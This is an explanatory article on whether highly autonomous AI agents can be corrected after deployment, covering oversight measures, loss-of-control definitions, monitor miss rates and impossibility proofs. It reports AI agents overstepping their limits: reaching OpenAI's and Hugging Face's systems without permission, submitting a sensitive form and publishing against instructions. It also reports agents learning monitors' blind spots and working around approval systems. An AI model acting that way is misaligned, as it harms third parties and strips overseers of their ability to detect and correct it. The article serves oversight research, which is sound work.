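# Controllability of highly autonomous AI systems and the limits of oversight after deployment

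## What do control, oversight and deployment mean for an autonomous AI system?

An AI system is controllable if people can bring its behaviour to an acceptable state with the means and time they have. (Control theory, a branch of engineering, gives the word a stricter mathematical meaning.) Companies and regulators rely on controllability whenever they plan to manage a risk by correcting a system already in use. Plans to monitor the system, repair it, restrict its access or switch it off all assume that somebody will notice the fault, still be able to reach the system and act in time. That assumption rarely fails for a spam filter, but it is much less secure for a system that chooses its own steps, works in many fields and runs for hours between human checks.

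Systems of that sort are AI agents, which are AI models connected to tools, such as a web browser, a code editor or a mailbox, so that they can take a series of actions towards a goal. Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026) contrasts agents, which perform tasks independently on a user's behalf, with chatbots, which respond to prompts. If a user asks about cheaper electricity, a chatbot writes a comparison of contracts, while an agent with the right access could sign the new contract and cancel the old one. A mistake in switching contracts is harder for the user to ignore than a mistake in a written comparison.

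### Autonomy, breadth and time horizon

A system's autonomy is the extent to which it chooses and carries out its own steps without a person's approval. This depends only partly on the model's skill. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguish an agent's affordances, which are the resources and opportunities for action in its environment, from its permissions, which are what it is authorised to do with them. For example, an agent connected to a mailbox has the affordance to send messages, but it may not have permission to send them without asking. The same model can therefore be much more autonomous in one company than in another.

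This makes autonomy hard to measure. Engineers have often ranked machines by level of autonomy, according to how much a person still decides. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) argue that such scales are weak because they focus on who decides and who acts. The failures that critics point to mostly begin earlier, when the person in charge has lost track of the situation or trusts the machine too much. Regulators have nonetheless begun to use autonomy as a category. According to the Hindustan Times, the Reserve Bank of India's draft guidance of June 2026 would have financial firms classify their models partly by level of autonomy and by the actions the models can take.

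Most evidence about autonomy comes from individual cases. Between May and July 2026, agents in training and testing at OpenAI got into parts of the company's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly set up in 2025, writes in *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* (2026) that no human directed the individual steps. The case is good evidence that current agents can carry out long chains of actions without human direction, but it doesn't show how often they do so.

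The second feature is breadth of domains. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, uses "general-purpose AI" for models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks across different contexts. Breadth matters for control because engineers can list in advance everything a narrow machine must never do, but nobody has such a list for an agent that both books travel and edits software. Manheim and Homewood's example of a narrow machine is a car's automated fuel injection, which runs far too fast for a human to supervise but needs no supervision because its designers know the whole range of situations it will meet. A general-purpose agent's competence also varies across tasks. Bengio and colleagues report gold-medal performance on International Mathematical Olympiad questions alongside trouble counting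 the objects in an image, so success at a hard task is a poor guide to how the same system will do on an easy one.

A system's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. An agent with a one-hour horizon completes tasks that would take a skilled person an hour, though the agent may well finish in minutes. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues put the length of programming tasks that agents could reliably complete at about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. The UN panel's preliminary report, from July 2026, estimated that the complexity of tasks AI can handle doubles every four to seven months, which could bring work that takes people days or weeks within reach, according to the Reuters account in Business Standard, *Unchecked AI may pose catastrophic risks, warns UN panel preliminary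 report*.

The half-hour figure refers to coding tasks that agents complete reliably. At a lower success rate, the same agents have a longer horizon, so two published numbers can differ widely without contradicting each other. The figure is also dated, since at the panel's rate it would have doubled at least once between February and October. However, Bengio and colleagues note that leading systems still struggle to recover from basic errors in longer workflows, which a single figure for task length can hide. Tests have also become less reliable because models more often distinguish them from real use. The trend is still clear enough for the question of correction. Agents complete more work between human checks, so people have more to review at each one.

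### Control and oversight

Laws and company policies often use "control" and "oversight" interchangeably. Manheim and Homewood reviewed how management research and AI governance use the two words, and proposed a distinction. In their account, control consists of operational measures that people set before a system runs or apply while it is running to prevent a failure, such as a limit on the dose a hospital pump can deliver. Oversight takes place after the event, or at the level of policy and management, and aims to detect failures, remedy them or give people a reason to avoid the next one, as when the hospital reviews dosing errors each month.

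Oversight can be active or passive. In active oversight, a person monitors the system in real time and either intervenes or fixes what has gone wrong, like an inspector who removes defective products at the end of an automated production line. In passive oversight, nobody monitors the system in real time, and people respond later or when an alarm goes off. For example, a bank may discover a fraudulent payment the next day and reverse it, which works well because the cost of doing so is acceptable. Much passive oversight does not undo the damage, such as an accident report that only helps the next operator.

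The distinction between control and oversight depends on where the system's boundary is drawn. The inspector's work is a control if she counts as part of the production line, and oversight if she doesn't. Manheim and Homewood concede this and treat the boundary as a choice that managers have to make and document. This weakens the distinction in theory, but it remains useful in practice because operators who apply it have to state which mechanism stops a given failure, and when.

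Their most important point is that preventive oversight requires control. Software that flags an anomaly prevents nothing unless the person who receives the alert can intervene. Similarly, in red-teaming, testers who try to provoke failures before release may find a fault, but somebody then has to change the system.

*Who Can Say No?* (McKee, 2026) starts from the organisation and sets a more demanding standard, under which control exists only if a particular person can spot a serious problem, contest the decision, halt the system and undo the result, and stands to lose something by not acting. This definition counts undoing the result as part of control, whereas Manheim and Homewood keep remedies separate. But it covers a failure that their scheme can miss, since a company may have excellent monitoring software and a working shutdown command but no employee with both the authority and the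 motive to use them.

### The measures available after deployment

Post-deployment mitigation is any measure that reduces risk once a system is in use. The usual measures are a mixture of control and oversight. The right-hand column below applies Manheim and Homewood's definitions. They do not discuss rollback by name, but its classification follows from the bank example.

| Measure | What it does | Control or oversight |
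|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | People or software watch the agent's actions and raise an alarm when something looks wrong. | Oversight |
| Human approval | A person has to agree before the agent takes a given step. | Control |
| Patching | Developers change the model, its instructions or the surrounding software to remove a fault. | Oversight that leads to a new control |
| Withdrawing permissions | The operator takes away the agent's authority to use a tool, an account or a set of data. | Oversight that leads to a new control |
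| Rollback | The operator returns to an earlier version of the system, or undoes what the system has done. | Oversight (remedy) |
| Shutdown | The operator stops the system from running. | Control |
| Incident reporting | Companies record failures and near misses and pass them on, so that others can avoid a repeat. | Oversight (passive) |
| Liability | The law makes a company pay for the harm it causes, which gives it a reason to prevent harm. | Oversight (passive) |

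Human approval is the only measure here that can stop an action before anyone has noticed a problem. The others either consist of noticing problems or start once someone has noticed one. Manheim and Homewood call the ability to detect failures the indispensable condition of oversight, though it is one of several conditions, which differ from measure to measure. In some automated processes, however, human approval is a formality, and the designers never built the process to take account of the person's judgement. Manheim and Homewood are bluntest about passive measures, which they say may discharge a manager's responsibilities but are insufficient for preventing a loss of control.

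### Why use inside a laboratory counts, and why scaling reopens the question

Deployment means putting a system to real use rather than testing it, and it includes use inside the company that built the system. Internal use counts because an agent's reach depends on its access, which it can have without being sold to an outside customer. An agent that writes a laboratory's software or runs its experiments may already hold working accounts and handle valuable data. Stix and colleagues list AI research and development, critical national infrastructure and the military as examples of high-stakes settings. Manheim and Homewood grade companies' supervision on a five-step scale and reserve the top grade for teams that publish their safeguards even before internal deployment.

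Some direct evidence supports this view. In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had done things nobody intended, both in tests and in the company's own day-to-day use. In one case, Claude filled in a sensitive form on a live website and sent it off. *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review, adds that several of the cases arose in regular work with agents and that the company reported minimal real-world impact. A rule that took effect only at public release would have missed these cases. It would also have missed the OpenAI agents, which reached another company's live systems during training and testing, and so outside deployment.

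AI systems used internally also help build the next generation of systems. One of McKee's questions for any AI developer is what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it. This can only happen inside a laboratory, before there is a product to recall.

Evidence that people can correct a system applies to the system as it was when they tried, in the setting where they tried, so further scaling raises the same question as first use. Manheim and Homewood illustrate this with a self-driving car whose safety arrangements assume that an adult passenger can take over in heavy rain. Those arrangements no longer work when the owner sends the car to fetch children from school, even though the car itself is unchanged. An AI agent's setting can change in the same way, and so can the agent itself. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers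 apply after a model's initial training, including letting the model use more computing power while it works out an answer. An operator can therefore make an agent already in service more capable, or give it new tools and permissions, without anything resembling a release.

The UN panel draws a similar lesson from the summer's events in its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). In the panel's view, stopping these agents does not guarantee that people can control more capable ones, and it is not yet known whether today's safeguards will work once agents can understand them and plan around them. The panel does not claim to have shown that safeguards will fail, but the lack of evidence means that a company scaling up a system needs new grounds for believing it can still correct the system afterward.

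### What counts as loss of control

Experts have no agreed definition of loss of control. They differ over how the loss comes about, how bad it has to be and whether people can recover from it.

The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al., 2025) distinguishes passive from active loss of control. In passive loss of control, people delegate important decisions to AI systems whose decisions are "too opaque, complex, or fast to allow for or incentivise meaningful oversight". For example, a lender would be moving towards passive loss of control if its staff gradually stopped questioning the credit decisions of an agent they could not follow. In active loss of control, AI systems behave in ways that undermine human control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) attributes the passive form to competitive pressure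 and strong trust in AI decisions. It focuses on unintended active loss of control, on the ground that a system that resists correction is harder to recover from than one that is merely unpredictable.

In active loss of control, the system works against monitoring or shutdown commands. In passive loss of control, all the post-deployment measures may still work, but people no longer have the understanding or the incentive to use them. Experts disagree about how likely active loss of control is in the next several years, which the 2025 report attributes to mixed evidence.

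The 2025 report's definition of loss of control required AI systems to operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The 2026 edition requires only that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible", so a loss can now qualify even if people recover from it. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) quotes and adopts this definition. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI uses a looser definition, in which humans lose the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025). It does not require the loss to be permanent.

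Stix and colleagues respond to this disorder with degrees. They placed 12 scenarios from the literature on two axes: severity, meaning how many people an event affects and how badly, and persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the course of the harm. From the result they derived three categories:

- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience and is relatively easy to contain. It stays below the threshold of economic damage that US agencies use to mark an event of national importance.
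- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage or suffering. People can contain it, with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- **Strict loss of control** is maximally severe and permanent, as in human extinction.

The scheme gives officials terms for small failures, so that they need not ignore them or treat each one as a catastrophe. However, it has little empirical support. Stix and colleagues used economic impact as a proxy for both axes, on arbitrary scales from 0 to 100, and acknowledge that the boundaries are not exact. They also left out scenarios of human disempowerment as too uncertain, which probably excludes much of the passive form. A permanent loss that people survive does not fit easily into the scheme, although *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* predicts that some irrecoverable cases would end in humanity's lasting marginalisation rather than its extinction.

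In its September 2026 brief, the UN panel says people have lost control of an autonomous AI system once they "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" it. This definition requires no minimum damage or duration. It is the most practical of the definitions for judging measures after deployment, because it concerns what people are able to do, which an investigator can examine before a disaster occurs.

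Whether loss of control has already happened depends on how it is defined. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told a conference in November 2026 that "significant loss of control events" were already occurring, and cited the OpenAI agents, according to the Hindustan Times. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which keeps the condition that there be no clear path back, holds that current capabilities are insufficient for loss of control. These statements are compatible because Russell is describing a company that temporarily did not control some of its own computers, while the Singapore document is describing a loss of control that nobody knows how to reverse. The panel's brief does not predict severe loss of control, but it does not treat that uncertainty as a sign that these systems will stay controllable.

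The Eurasia Review article adds a deadline, which none of these definitions includes. By its standard, control of an operation has failed when the accountable people cannot prevent, interrupt or contain consequential unauthorised actions within the time the task requires. The article gives the hypothetical example of a military supply system whose operator suspends its authority to redirect shipments. The screen confirms the order, but a second agent, to which the system had delegated part of the work, keeps issuing changes until it is too late to cancel them safely. The example involves no intention to resist, and the operator might regain full command an hour later, but the shipments would already be on their way to the wrong place.

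## What must be true for a correction after deployment to work?

A correction comes last in a sequence of steps, and it works only if the earlier steps have worked too. Suppose that a wholesaler uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers, and that one morning the agent starts paying a supplier that doesn't exist. The wholesaler can put this right only if seven things are true:

1. A person or a monitoring program detects the payments.
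2. Somebody understands what the agent is doing well enough to choose a remedy.
3. Somebody judges that the problem needs action now.
4. A person with the authority to stop the agent hears about it.
5. That person has the technical reach to do so, for example by suspending the agent's access to the bank account.
6. The stop comes while the bank can still recall the money.
7. Neither the agent nor any other software counteracts the correction.

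A correction works only if all seven conditions hold, so meeting one fully doesn't make up for failing another. For example, a shutdown command that never fails is no use if nobody has noticed the payments it needs to stop. Small failure rates also compound. If each condition held in 95% of cases, independently of the others, all seven would hold in only about 70%.

For companies that have no better measure, Manheim and Homewood propose a similar one that multiplies the rates of coverage, detection and remediation. If a company monitors 90% of an agent's work, finds 95% of the failures in that part and repairs 80% of what it finds, it corrects about 68% of all failures. The measure is crude because it counts a deleted database and a misspelt name as one failure each and ignores how long the repair took. Manheim and Homewood therefore also want companies to specify, for every risk and every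 method of supervision, how fast the failure unfolds, how severe the harm is and how easily people can detect it. Oversight after the event also requires that somebody can reverse the action or at least limit its consequences.

### Noticing, understanding and judging a failure

Mistakes are easiest to detect when there is a right answer to check against, such as the invoice a payment should match. A lecturer at Gresham College (2026) says that general-purpose systems, by contrast, have no single ground truth for their performance, so people have to rely on filtering, monitoring and human involvement. An agent that works in many fields is therefore harder to monitor than a narrow one, even if it makes no more mistakes.

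Long running times cause a different difficulty. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) warns that each step an agent takes can look acceptable while the whole sequence leads to an outcome nobody would have approved. A monitor that checks one action at a time would find nothing wrong. Daniel Alabi, an engineer at the University of Illinois, says in Ramesh's *When the sandbox won't hold* (2026) that a long task can also create new risks as it proceeds. He thinks each change in what the agent can do should prompt a new decision about whether to continue the task.

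Some failures also generate data that hide them. Manheim and Homewood mention predictive policing, in which police send officers to a district because of a forecast, the officers record more crime there, and the records then seem to confirm the forecast.

People who notice a failure may still not understand it. Reviewers miss mistakes because they are fallible or because they don't know enough to recognise them, and according to Manheim and Homewood, further review helps only with fallibility. Five reviewers who don't understand a program can all approve the same bad change. The lack of knowledge is a bigger problem when an agent does many kinds of work, because an agent that drafts contracts, edits software and keeps accounts needs reviewers who know all three fields. When many copies of an agent are running, investigators also have to work out which one did what. After a swarm of OpenAI's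 agents attacked Hugging Face, three outside researchers spent six days investigating how and why the agents had coordinated, and their report runs to 91 pages, according to the newsletter Platformer.

Somebody then has to decide that the failure justifies an interruption, and organisations often discourage staff from raising the alarm. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) describes a dilemma in setting the threshold for action: false alarms erode trust in the warnings and create pressure to relax them, while missed alarms let harm build up. The dilemma is worse when many copies of a system are running. If the copies together take 50,000 actions a week, five of them harmful, and a monitor wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, staff receive about 500 false alarms and at most five real ones. Stopping the agents at every alarm would make them nearly useless.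 A pause is also more disruptive when it interrupts a task that has run for days.

### Authority, reach and counteraction

The person who understands a failure may work for an organisation that lacks the authority to correct it. Mengesha notes that no single actor has authority across all the domains that a serious AI failure could affect, and gives the example of a cybersecurity failure that spreads to the biosafety procedures of research laboratories. The AI company could suspend its model but could not close a laboratory, and the laboratory's managers could close it but could not suspend the model. Mengesha criticises developers' safety policies for assuming that prevention will succeed. In a crisis, the organisations involved would be discussing their responses for the first time, or acting without knowing how the others had decided on theirs.

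The Hugging Face attack divided authority and reach in this way. Hugging Face revoked credentials and tightened its own systems, but the agents were running on OpenAI's computers. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) notes that the agents' weights, the numbers that make up the models, stayed there throughout. OpenAI therefore kept the technical reach to stop them, and the weaknesses were in detection and understanding. If an agent had copied its weights to someone else's computers, stopping the original would not have stopped the copy.

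A correction may also fail to reach everything an agent has set up. Over a long run, an agent may open accounts, schedule jobs and delegate work, and whoever suspends it has to find all of these. A forgotten job that restarts the agent is enough to undo the correction. OpenAI reports that a model working over long periods can learn the blind spots of an approval system and work around it. Such a model may treat a new restriction as one more obstacle to its goal.

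### The time condition

Even when every other link holds, the correction has to come soon enough:

*detection delay + decision delay + enforcement delay < time to irreversible harm*

The decision delay includes the time people need to understand the failure. Manheim and Homewood describe the same mismatch, in which harm occurs before the control system can react or, where people are involved, before they can understand and react.

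If the wholesaler's agent sends a false payment at nine in the morning and the bank can recall it until six, the company has nine hours to act. A monitor may flag the payment at eleven, an accountant may decide at half past two that it is fraudulent, and an administrator may suspend the agent and recall the money by three, with three hours to spare. If the same alert arrives on a Saturday and nobody reads it until Monday, it is too late to recall the money. The company therefore has to plan for the slowest response it might give, rather than the average.

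Events in the summer of 2026 give some evidence about real delays. According to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*, five days passed between Hugging Face's report of the intrusion and OpenAI's confirmation that its agents were responsible. OpenAI may have known earlier, so five days is only a rough indication of how long it took to work out what had happened. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) lists among the repairs an alerting system that reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. This lets people start work sooner but doesn't shorten the investigation that follows. The Institute for Security and Technology, a US policy organisation, had tested the whole response a year earlier in two exercises about a time-sensitive loss of control at an AI laboratory. Its *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* concludes that monitoring and response lag well behind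 what current and near-future models can do. Such exercises show how people act in an invented scenario, which helps find gaps but doesn't measure how long a real response would take.

The time before harm becomes irreversible varies far more than the delays do. A payment may stay recoverable for hours, but the disclosure of a confidential file can't be undone once a stranger has read it. OpenAI quickly withdrew a result that its long-running model had published against instructions, but other people had already seen and used it. No response is fast enough for actions like these, so only a control that acts beforehand can help.

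An operator can correct an agent in time either by responding faster or by restricting it to actions that stay reversible for longer than a response takes. Such restrictions are hard to set for an agent that works in many fields, because the operator has to know which of its possible actions, across all those fields, would become irreversible soonest. When many copies of the agent share a fault, the response time is the time it takes to stop all of them.

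### How a good monitor still misses harmful actions

Small error rates add up quickly, as an invented example shows. Suppose again that copies of an agent take 50,000 actions a week, that one action in 10,000 is harmful, and that a monitor misses 5% of the harmful ones. The agents take five harmful actions a week on average, and the monitor misses 0.25 of them, or one every four weeks. If the misses are independent, the chance of at least one miss is about 22% in a week (1 − e^(−0.25)) and about 92% in ten weeks (1 − e^(−2.5)). To keep the ten-week figure below 5%, the monitor would have to catch about 99.9% of harmful actions instead of 95%.

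Someone may discover a missed action later from its effects, but the discovery helps only if there is still time to correct the problem before the harm becomes irreversible.

The calculation assumes that one harmful action doesn't make another more likely, and that the same is true of misses. The table shows how the result changes under different assumptions and with some of the figures changed.

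| Case | Average misses per week | Chance of at least one miss in a week | Chance in ten weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor, independent misses | 0.25 | 22% | 92% |
| The same, with ten times as many copies | 2.5 | 92% | Almost 100% |
| Two equally good monitors that miss independently | 0.0125 | 1% | 12% |
| Two monitors with identical blind spots | 0.25 | 22% | 92% |
| A monitor that misses everything in 5% of weeks and nothing in the rest | 0.25 | 5% | 40% |
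| A 5% chance that the monitor can never detect this kind of action | 0.25 | 5% | 5% |

When misses are correlated, the monitor is less likely to miss anything at all, but the consequences are much worse when it does. If it can never detect this kind of action, it misses about 50 in ten weeks, and staff never receive the alert that would start a correction. When misses are independent, the same monitor catches 19 similar actions for each one it misses, so staff soon learn that something is wrong.

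There is good reason to expect correlated failures, because copies of one model share the same parameters and tend to share the same faults, and two monitors built on similar models may overlook the same things. An agent that learns a monitor's blind spots further undermines the independence assumption and raises the miss rate above 5%. If the miss rate rose to 50%, the risk would reach 92% in one week instead of the ten weeks implied by the original figures.

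### The case for iterative deployment

OpenAI accepts much of this and concludes that companies learn to control their systems by deploying them carefully. It argues that test conditions never perfectly match actual use, so no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, however long a company delays release. It says a company should therefore give a few people access, monitor their use closely and pause when something goes wrong. The company can then build new tests and safeguards from the failure and restore access in stages. OpenAI followed this routine with the long-running model, which it was using internally, and reports that improving the model on tests derived from real incidents led to safer behaviour in use.

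To check its new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved before. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be of low severity. It had also observed no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it restored access. These results are evidence that OpenAI could repair the failures it had found, but they are weak evidence about other failures because it chose the tasks from known cases, graded the results itself and gave no figures.

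Iterative deployment makes several of these conditions easier to meet. Close monitoring improves detection, and every investigated incident adds to understanding. A company that has committed to pausing has settled part of the judgement in advance. As long as it runs every copy itself, it keeps both the authority and the technical means to correct the system, but it can't recall a model's weights once it has published them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that a developer can responsibly move faster with a closed system than an open one, because it has much better options if something goes wrong.

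However, the argument assumes that the first serious failure will be visible and reversible, as the time condition requires. A small trial also reveals little about rare failures. If an agent causes serious harm in one session in 10,000, a trial of 1,000 sessions has a 90% chance of showing none. At 100,000 sessions a week, the same agent would cause ten such harms weekly. Starting small still limits the damage from common failures and gives the company time to find them.

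Mowshowitz supports iterative deployment at current levels of capability, but thinks its main weakness is the assumption that progress is continuous. *How We Think About Safety and Alignment*, an earlier OpenAI document, argued that progress is continuous and that the way to make the next system safe is therefore to learn from the current one. Mowshowitz replies that there can be abrupt changes between models, after which the old precautions no longer work or no longer match the threat. He expects safeguards to fail at the same time as the danger grows, since greater capability may cause both. He argues that iterative deployment is valuable only if developers use it partly to work out when to stop.

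OpenAI and Mowshowitz disagree even about GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI at first withheld for fear of misuse. OpenAI later came to think this was more caution than the model's power warranted. Mowshowitz thinks the fears look silly only in hindsight, and that the staged release worked because it let OpenAI test whether the model was harmful while OpenAI could still switch it off.

It is also disputed whether learning in this way is fast enough. Mengesha describes how institutions in nuclear safety, pandemic preparedness and critical infrastructure protection built up trust and shared procedures over decades of practice, but argues that this kind of learning is undesirable or infeasible for AI because the potential harm is greater and response times are shorter. OpenAI's pause is a partial counterexample, since the company learned from a failure within weeks, though it did not need anyone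 else's cooperation to do so.

The method also does not cover failures during testing, such as the Hugging Face attack. The models involved were running under reduced safeguards, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and another company suffered part of the harm.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, doubt that advanced AI poses a new kind of control problem. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, and argue that people can stay in control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. In a later guide in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, they stress that "normal" doesn't mean predictable, since powerful technologies, from cars to social media, have regularly had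 social effects that nobody could foresee.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that organisations adopt AI slowly where mistakes could do serious harm. They compiled about 50 uses of prediction in decisions about individuals, such as criminal risk and insurance, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. They attribute this largely to safety, because engineers can't easily anticipate how a complex model will behave outside the laboratory. A sepsis prediction tool from the software company Epic seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to trust a system with major tasks only after it has performed well on minor ones. For example, if a robot stole paper clips because its owner had asked for them quickly, its makers would shut it down and redesign it.

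The other part is the means of control. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that a person can't usefully approve every action, because either the approval becomes a rubber stamp or a less careful competitor wins. But engineers have many options between that and trusting the model completely. Circuit breakers halt a system when it crosses a safety threshold, as exchanges have done since the "flash crash" of 2010. Fail-safes return a faulty system to a safe state. Under the principle of least privilege, each program gets only the access its task requires. Designers can also make actions reversible. Narayanan and Kapoor add that few tasks need superhuman speed, and that in those that do, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, narrow automated tools do the fast work while people keep control of the whole.

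A circuit breaker helps meet the time condition by nearly eliminating the decision delay for failures its designers foresaw, and reversible actions help by lengthening the time available to correct all the others. Slow adoption helps with understanding and authority, because it gives regulators and managers time to learn what a system does and decide who answers for it. Commercial pressure may also support good judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that Waymo, which has the strongest safety record of the four self-driving car companies they compare, has done better than Cruise and Uber, whose projects failed partly because of safety problems. Four companies are a small sample, and Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the link between safety and success was much weaker in social media, where harm is hard to trace to a product.

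Adoption has been slow in the past, but the blogger oliviahelens argues in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that gradual early impacts don't show that AI is continuous with earlier technologies. The sepsis tool's failure supports Narayanan and Kapoor's case for caution, but hospitals had already adopted the tool when its weakness became clear. Narayanan and Kapoor also recognise that companies will always be tempted to let AI complete larger tasks from end to end. They expect the resulting risks to act as a natural check, which assumes that companies will notice those risks early and bear the consequences.

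More fundamentally, the adoption argument applies only to access that organisations choose to grant. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face's systems without permission, so Hugging Face's caution in adopting AI would have made no difference. Familiar defences still helped Hugging Face detect and contain the intrusion. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that the main protection against misaligned AI lies outside the model, in well-defended infrastructure. The incident fits less well with their expectation that agents trained to pursue a single objective over long periods will be more ineffective than dangerous. According to OpenAI, the persistence that makes its long-running model useful also gives it more opportunities for unwanted actions.

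Narayanan and Kapoor rely most heavily on the assumption that the system won't defeat the correction. They call deception by AI systems an engineering problem, arguing that defenders can examine a model's internals and use other AI systems to detect deceit. They add that the ability to examine a model's internals depends on how developers design the system and how much they invest in understanding it. They leave military AI out of their analysis, so their conclusions don't extend to some of the settings where delay would do the most harm.

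In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Narayanan and Kapoor say the adoption argument never applied to misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to adopt anything. An agent that exceeds its permissions doesn't have to wait either. Against misuse they rely on resilience, meaning society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They prefer it to restrictions on who may have powerful models, which a single technical breakthrough could defeat. Resilience can lengthen the time before harm becomes irreversible, even when nobody can reach the system that caused it. But it needs money and coordination from many bodies at once, and Narayanan and Kapoor describe governments' record so far as underwhelming. They expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be at real risk.

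## Can it be proved that an advanced AI system is controllable, or that it is not?

Engineers can prove by calculation that an operator will be able to correct certain machines. Several researchers have tried to prove the opposite about advanced AI, and others have looked for designs that would give an agent no reason to resist correction. Much of the mathematics is sound, so the dispute is mainly about whether real AI agents satisfy its assumptions.

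### What control theory can prove

Control theory describes a machine by its state, which is a list of numbers such as position and speed, and by the inputs an operator can apply. A system is controllable in this strict sense if some sequence of inputs takes it from any state to any other in finite time. The engineer Rudolf Kalman found a simple test for linear systems, in which the next state is a weighted sum of the current state and the input:

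*x(k+1) = A·x(k) + B·u(k)*

Here *x* is the state, with *n* components, *u* is the input, and the matrices *A* and *B* hold the weights. The system is controllable exactly when the matrix [*B*, *AB*, …, *Aⁿ⁻¹B*] has rank *n*, meaning that *n* of its columns are linearly independent. The columns of *B* give the directions in which an input immediately pushes the state, and the columns of *AB* give the effect of that push one step later.

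Suppose x1 is a correction that the operator builds up through the input u, and x2 measures a fault that doubles at every step. At each step, x1 becomes x1 + u and x2 becomes 2·x2 + x1. Then *B* is (1, 0) and *AB* is (1, 1), which point in different directions, so the rank is 2 and the system passes the test.

However, the test puts no limit on the size of the input. If u must stay between −1 and 1 and x1 starts at 0, the strongest possible correction is u = −1 at every step. The table shows what happens to the fault.

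| x2 at the start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 | Step 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 2.8 | 0.6 | −4.8 |
| 1.0 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| 1.1 | 2.2 | 3.4 | 4.8 | 6.6 | 9.2 | 13.4 | 20.8 |

The operator can bring the fault back to zero if it starts above 0 and below 1, though it may get much worse first. If it starts at 1 or above, no permitted sequence of inputs works, because the sum s = x1 + x2 becomes 2s + u at each step, and once s reaches 1, even the strongest correction can't reduce it.

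If the operator reacts three steps late, the fault has doubled three times, so the operator can correct it only if it started below 1/8. Each further step of delay halves the largest fault the operator can correct. A system can therefore pass Kalman's test and still be uncontrollable in practice because its operators are too weak or too slow.

The test also requires engineers to know *A* and *B*, and steering the system reliably requires enough feedback. An operator who could measure only x1 would learn nothing about the fault, because x1 doesn't depend on x2. Even an operator who measures x2 starts with some error, which doubles at each step, so new measurements must at least halve it each time to stop it growing. Engineers can prove that they can steer the motor of a robot arm. They can't yet prove this for an AI agent that decides where the arm should go, because nobody has such equations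 for an agent, whose behaviour depends on billions of parameters and on everything it has read or changed during its task.

W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist and pioneer of cybernetics (the study of regulation in machines and living things), stated a more general limit, the law of requisite variety. It holds that a regulator needs enough different responses to match the disturbances it faces. If there are 12 disturbances and four responses, and no response leads to the same outcome for two disturbances, the regulator can't reduce the number of outcomes below three. If only one outcome is acceptable, the regulator will sometimes fail. Roger Conant and Ashby later proved that the simplest optimal regulator of a system must act as a model of that system, so people would also need to know the system to regulate it this way.

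An agent that works in many fields can go wrong in more ways than its supervisor has specific remedies for. But how much the law restricts control depends on outcomes. If a stopped system is always safe, shutdown leads to the same acceptable outcome whatever the fault, so one response is enough for thousands of faults. The law is more restrictive when stopping itself does harm, as it might if an agent were halfway through moving a hospital's patient records.

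### The argument from the halting problem

The best-known impossibility proof concerns superintelligence, a hypothetical system far more intelligent than the best human minds. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, which a journal published in 2021, make a generous assumption, namely that somebody has already defined harm precisely enough to program it. They then ask whether any procedure could check in advance if a given program will do harm. Their proof relies on the halting problem. In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program eventually stops or runs forever. The proof has five steps:

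1. Suppose that there is a procedure called Harm. It takes any program and any input, always finishes, and correctly answers whether running the program will harm people.
2. Take any program T and input I, and write a new program called HaltHarm. It first runs T on I, cut off from the outside world. If that run ever ends, HaltHarm does something harmful.
3. HaltHarm therefore does harm if T stops on I, and otherwise does none.
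4. Applying Harm to HaltHarm would thus reveal whether T stops, whichever T and I we chose.
5. Turing proved that no procedure can do this, so Harm can't exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues extend the argument from programs in general to a superintelligence by assuming that it could simulate any other program and that its input could be as complex as the state of the world. They add that, by Rice's theorem, the same limit applies to every non-trivial property of a program's behaviour, so people might not even be able to tell whether a machine is superintelligent.

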